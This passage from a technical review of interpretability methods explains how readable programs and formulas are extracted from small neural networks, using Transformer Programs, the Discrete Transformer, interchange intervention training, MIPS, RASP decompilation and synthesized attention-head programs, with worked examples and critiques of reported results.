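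Reading the code also revealed a failure that testing had missed. One program, which had to output how often each number appears in its input, scored 100% on test data. Given seven 4s, it counted them correctly but output six, because no training example had required the answer "seven" and the program had no label for it. After the researchers added training examples with higher counts, five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

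The final step, which replaces blended choices with all-or-nothing ones, can greatly reduce accuracy. Part-way through training, one addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right with blended choices, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

### Recovering formulas for continuous variables

Transformer Programs work with categories and whole-number counts. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream is a list of ordinary numbers. Each module appends a new number to the list and leaves the old ones unchanged, so features can't overlap in superposition. Attention heads only move numbers between positions, and small perceptrons do the arithmetic, usually with two inputs and one output each.

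To extract a program, the analyst first tests whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as always copying from the previous position or always copying the largest recent value. For each perceptron, she records inputs and outputs and uses symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits them. She then substitutes the formulas into one another, starting from the output.

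One network learned to say whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and y, is 1. The extracted program computes

v = 3.57 (x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56 v + 0.17 x + 0.17 y.

This multiplies out to almost exactly x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The variable v has its own coordinate, but its value isn't quite the answer. It is about −0.01 when both bits are 0, −1.47 when they differ and 0.63 when both are 1. Copying v from one input to another and rounding the output gives the first input's answer for every pair of inputs, so v would have perfect IIA as the variable for "the bits differ". Before rounding, the output can be wrong by about 0.35, because x and y also contribute to it directly.

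The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Accuracy on the other four ranged from 99% on binary addition to 2% on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field. On five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, the typical error was below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the success rate applies only to tasks suited to the method. They also acknowledge that the restrictions limit what the network can compute, and that combining information from many positions may require more layers as inputs get longer.

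The design also affects which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used arithmetic in a perceptron. When Zhang and colleagues removed the perceptrons, it used an attention head that copied the larger number. Both programs are correct, so a program extracted from a specially designed network is weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

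### Training a variable into a chosen place

Interchange intervention training (IIT) keeps the ordinary architecture and changes the training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, choose a causal model and assign each of its variables to fixed neurons before training. They swap those neurons' values between inputs and train the network to give the output that the causal model predicts. DAS later used the same kind of loss to learn a rotation while leaving the network fixed.

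Their example is a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1:

h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2

h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1 is positive. Its output is correct for all four inputs, but not after every swap. With [0, 1] as the base and [1, 0] as the source, copying h1 from the source gives 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false". The causal model outputs "true" because both variables are now 1. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

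After one step of IIT, the main weights have risen to about 0.50 and 0.55, and the constant has changed from −1 to −0.95. The same swap now gives about 0.13, and the network's ordinary answers are unchanged. Training brought IIA to 100% without changing the two weights of 0.05, so each neuron still depends slightly on the other input.

If the loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on an image task, a navigation task and a language task with BERT. In all three, networks trained with IIT generalised better than those trained with data augmentation or on extra prediction tasks, and they matched their causal models more closely. Separating variables therefore didn't reduce accuracy in these experiments, at least when the researchers already knew a good causal model.

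The researcher still has to choose the location, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different choices can give different results. A high IIA after IIT shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the network would have learned the same variables without it.

### Reading several integers from one state

For ordinary recurrent networks, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which extracts a program after training. MIPS looks for whole numbers k that explain each of the network's hidden states h as

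h = A k + b,

where k is a list of integers and A and b are the same for every state. The states then lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched and slanted.

The method is simple when the states encode one integer. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the states are 0.2 plus 1.5 times the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, respectively.

Now take a network that outputs the sum of the last two numbers it has read, so it has to remember both. As an invented example, suppose that its two neurons store them as

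h = current × (2, 1) + previous × (1, 2) + (0.3, 0.1).

| Previous number | Current number | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.3, 0.1) |
| 0 | 1 | (2.3, 1.1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1.3, 2.1) |
| 4 | 3 | (10.3, 11.1) |

Each neuron combines both numbers. The first, for example, would also be 10.3 if the current number were 5 and the previous one 0. Together, the two neurons determine both numbers. Subtracting the offset from the last row leaves (10, 11), so the current number is (2 × 10 − 11)/3 = 3 and the previous one is (2 × 11 − 10)/3 = 4. If the next input is 5, the state becomes (13.3, 11.1), which decodes to a current number of 5 and a previous number of 3. MIPS tabulates such steps and searches for formulas that fit them. Here it would find that the new current number is the input, the new previous number is the old current one, and the output is their sum.

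The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) are not perpendicular, so the rotations used in DAS could not give each number its own coordinate. Michaud and colleagues report that the networks usually stored n integers in n dimensions along slanted directions.

The same lattice has other descriptions. The state (10.3, 11.1) also equals

7 × (2, 1) + 4 × (−1, 1) + (0.3, 0.1),

where 7 is the total and 4 is the previous number. This also leads to a correct program, and MIPS might prefer it, because it can simplify a lattice by choosing shorter directions. But the two descriptions disagree about what it means to change the previous number. Changing it from 4 to 9 gives an output of 12 if the current number stays at 3, but the output is still 7 if the total stays fixed. Both predictions are right for the corresponding change to the network, so fitting the lattice doesn't settle which variables are the network's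 own.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so the 30 failures occurred during extraction. In some, noise or non-linearity put a few wrong integers in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network used continuous variables, which the lattice can't represent.

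MIPS succeeded on several tasks, including binary addition, where it recovered the usual method of adding column by column. The network's hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry. The researchers then proved that the extracted program adds binary numbers of any length, which testing the network could not have shown. MIPS interprets such clusters by trying every way of assigning bit values to them. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this only works when the state holds very few bits.

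### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts RASP programs from small transformers that use the standard GPT-2 design. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting positions and combining the values found there.

The method keeps track of what went into each activation vector, so it doesn't have to separate the mixed vector afterwards. The residual stream is a sum, and the program gives each term its own variable. It starts with one variable for the token and another for its position. Each head in the first layer can gather information about both, so it adds two variables, and the perceptron adds one. With four heads, the first layer therefore has 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 variables. The number of variables doesn't depend on the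 number of dimensions in the vector and can exceed it. Any interference between variables remains in the matrices that describe how later parts of the network respond to each one.

This rewriting is exact if the network's layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, can be replaced by a fixed linear function. The resulting program is too long to read because the variables multiply with each layer. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text, it had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed everything that had little effect on the output and, where they could, replaced the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "the tokens are equal". This left three lines, which compute each character's share of the text, use the shares as scores and output the character with the highest score.

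Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program agreed with the network at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and also tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
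| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues conclude that the networks that failed probably use heuristics with no short program behind them. That is plausible, but decompilation would also fail if the method missed a short program. This may have happened with some of the five formal languages on which the network generalised but decompilation failed. In one of these cases, the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work in a network for matching brackets.

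The 90% criterion compares outputs on ordinary inputs. Each variable in the program corresponds to a known term in the residual stream, so an analyst could also swap one variable's term between two inputs and check whether the program predicts the new output. This would test whether the three-line program still describes the network when its variables change independently.

### Python programs for attention heads

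In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) extracted programs from pretrained language models. The programs replace only the weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens, and the network still moves the information.

For each head, the researchers showed a language model examples of the attention weights and asked it to write a Python function that predicts them from the text alone. They scored each program by the overlap between its weights P and the real ones R:

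overlap = sum of min(P, R) / sum of max(P, R).

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The best programs had an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. (An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, which the paper doesn't reconcile with the others.)

These averages use the best program in the whole collection for each head. For 96% of GPT-2's heads and almost all of TinyLlama's, that program was written for a different head. The programs written for each head averaged only 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. Many of the successful programs are therefore generic patterns, such as attending mostly to the first token.

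Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. With 25% of heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was as low as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5–10% of heads, so the attention pattern matters.

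Switching the heads off is a stricter comparison. This did more damage than replacing them with programs in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On question-answering tests, replacing 30–40% of the heads with programs didn't make the models much worse. But removing the same heads worked about as well until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues write that their method almost completely captures what up to 30–40% of heads do. The comparison doesn't support this for those two models, because if a model does about as well on a test without a head, doing well with a program in its place isn't evidence that the program captures what the head does.

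The programs also take the original text as input, even for heads in late layers. If an analyst swapped a variable in an earlier layer, the real head might attend to different tokens, but the program's output would not change. The program describes where the head usually attends, but not which of the model's variables cause it to attend there.

### Applying these methods to large language models

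Giving every variable its own coordinates would make a large model enormous. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If each head wrote any copied token to its own coordinates, as in the simplest Transformer Programs, each token would need about 7 million dimensions instead of the 768 it has now. Friedman and colleagues reduced the number for news text by describing each word with a few variables that have 32 values each, but those variables are harder to interpret than the words themselves. IIT doesn't require these extra dimensions. Researchers could use it to fix the location of a few important variables while the rest of the model learns freely, but they would need a causal model for each of those variables.

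The extraction results come from networks that were unusually easy to explain. Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest recurrent network that could learn each task, and such a network has little room for redundant or overlapping variables. Huang and colleagues kept the network that generalised best on each task, and their method doesn't yet cover the position encodings used in most current language models. Neither success rate is an estimate of how often extraction would work on a language model.

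Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, but suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string labels each position with the preceding token and then looks for a match, as the first Transformer Program did. Other researchers had already found heads that work this way in large language models, which is some evidence for the suggestion. The 28 neurons that do most of the addition in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B may be another example, since they form groups with identifiable roles.

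Even a complete program would be difficult to check on realistic inputs. Lee and colleagues used an automated solver to verify one small Transformer Program. The solver took about 100 minutes for inputs with a total length of seven, and had not finished length eight after eight hours. They could still run the program on every input of that length, because there were only 279,936. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible inputs of two tokens.
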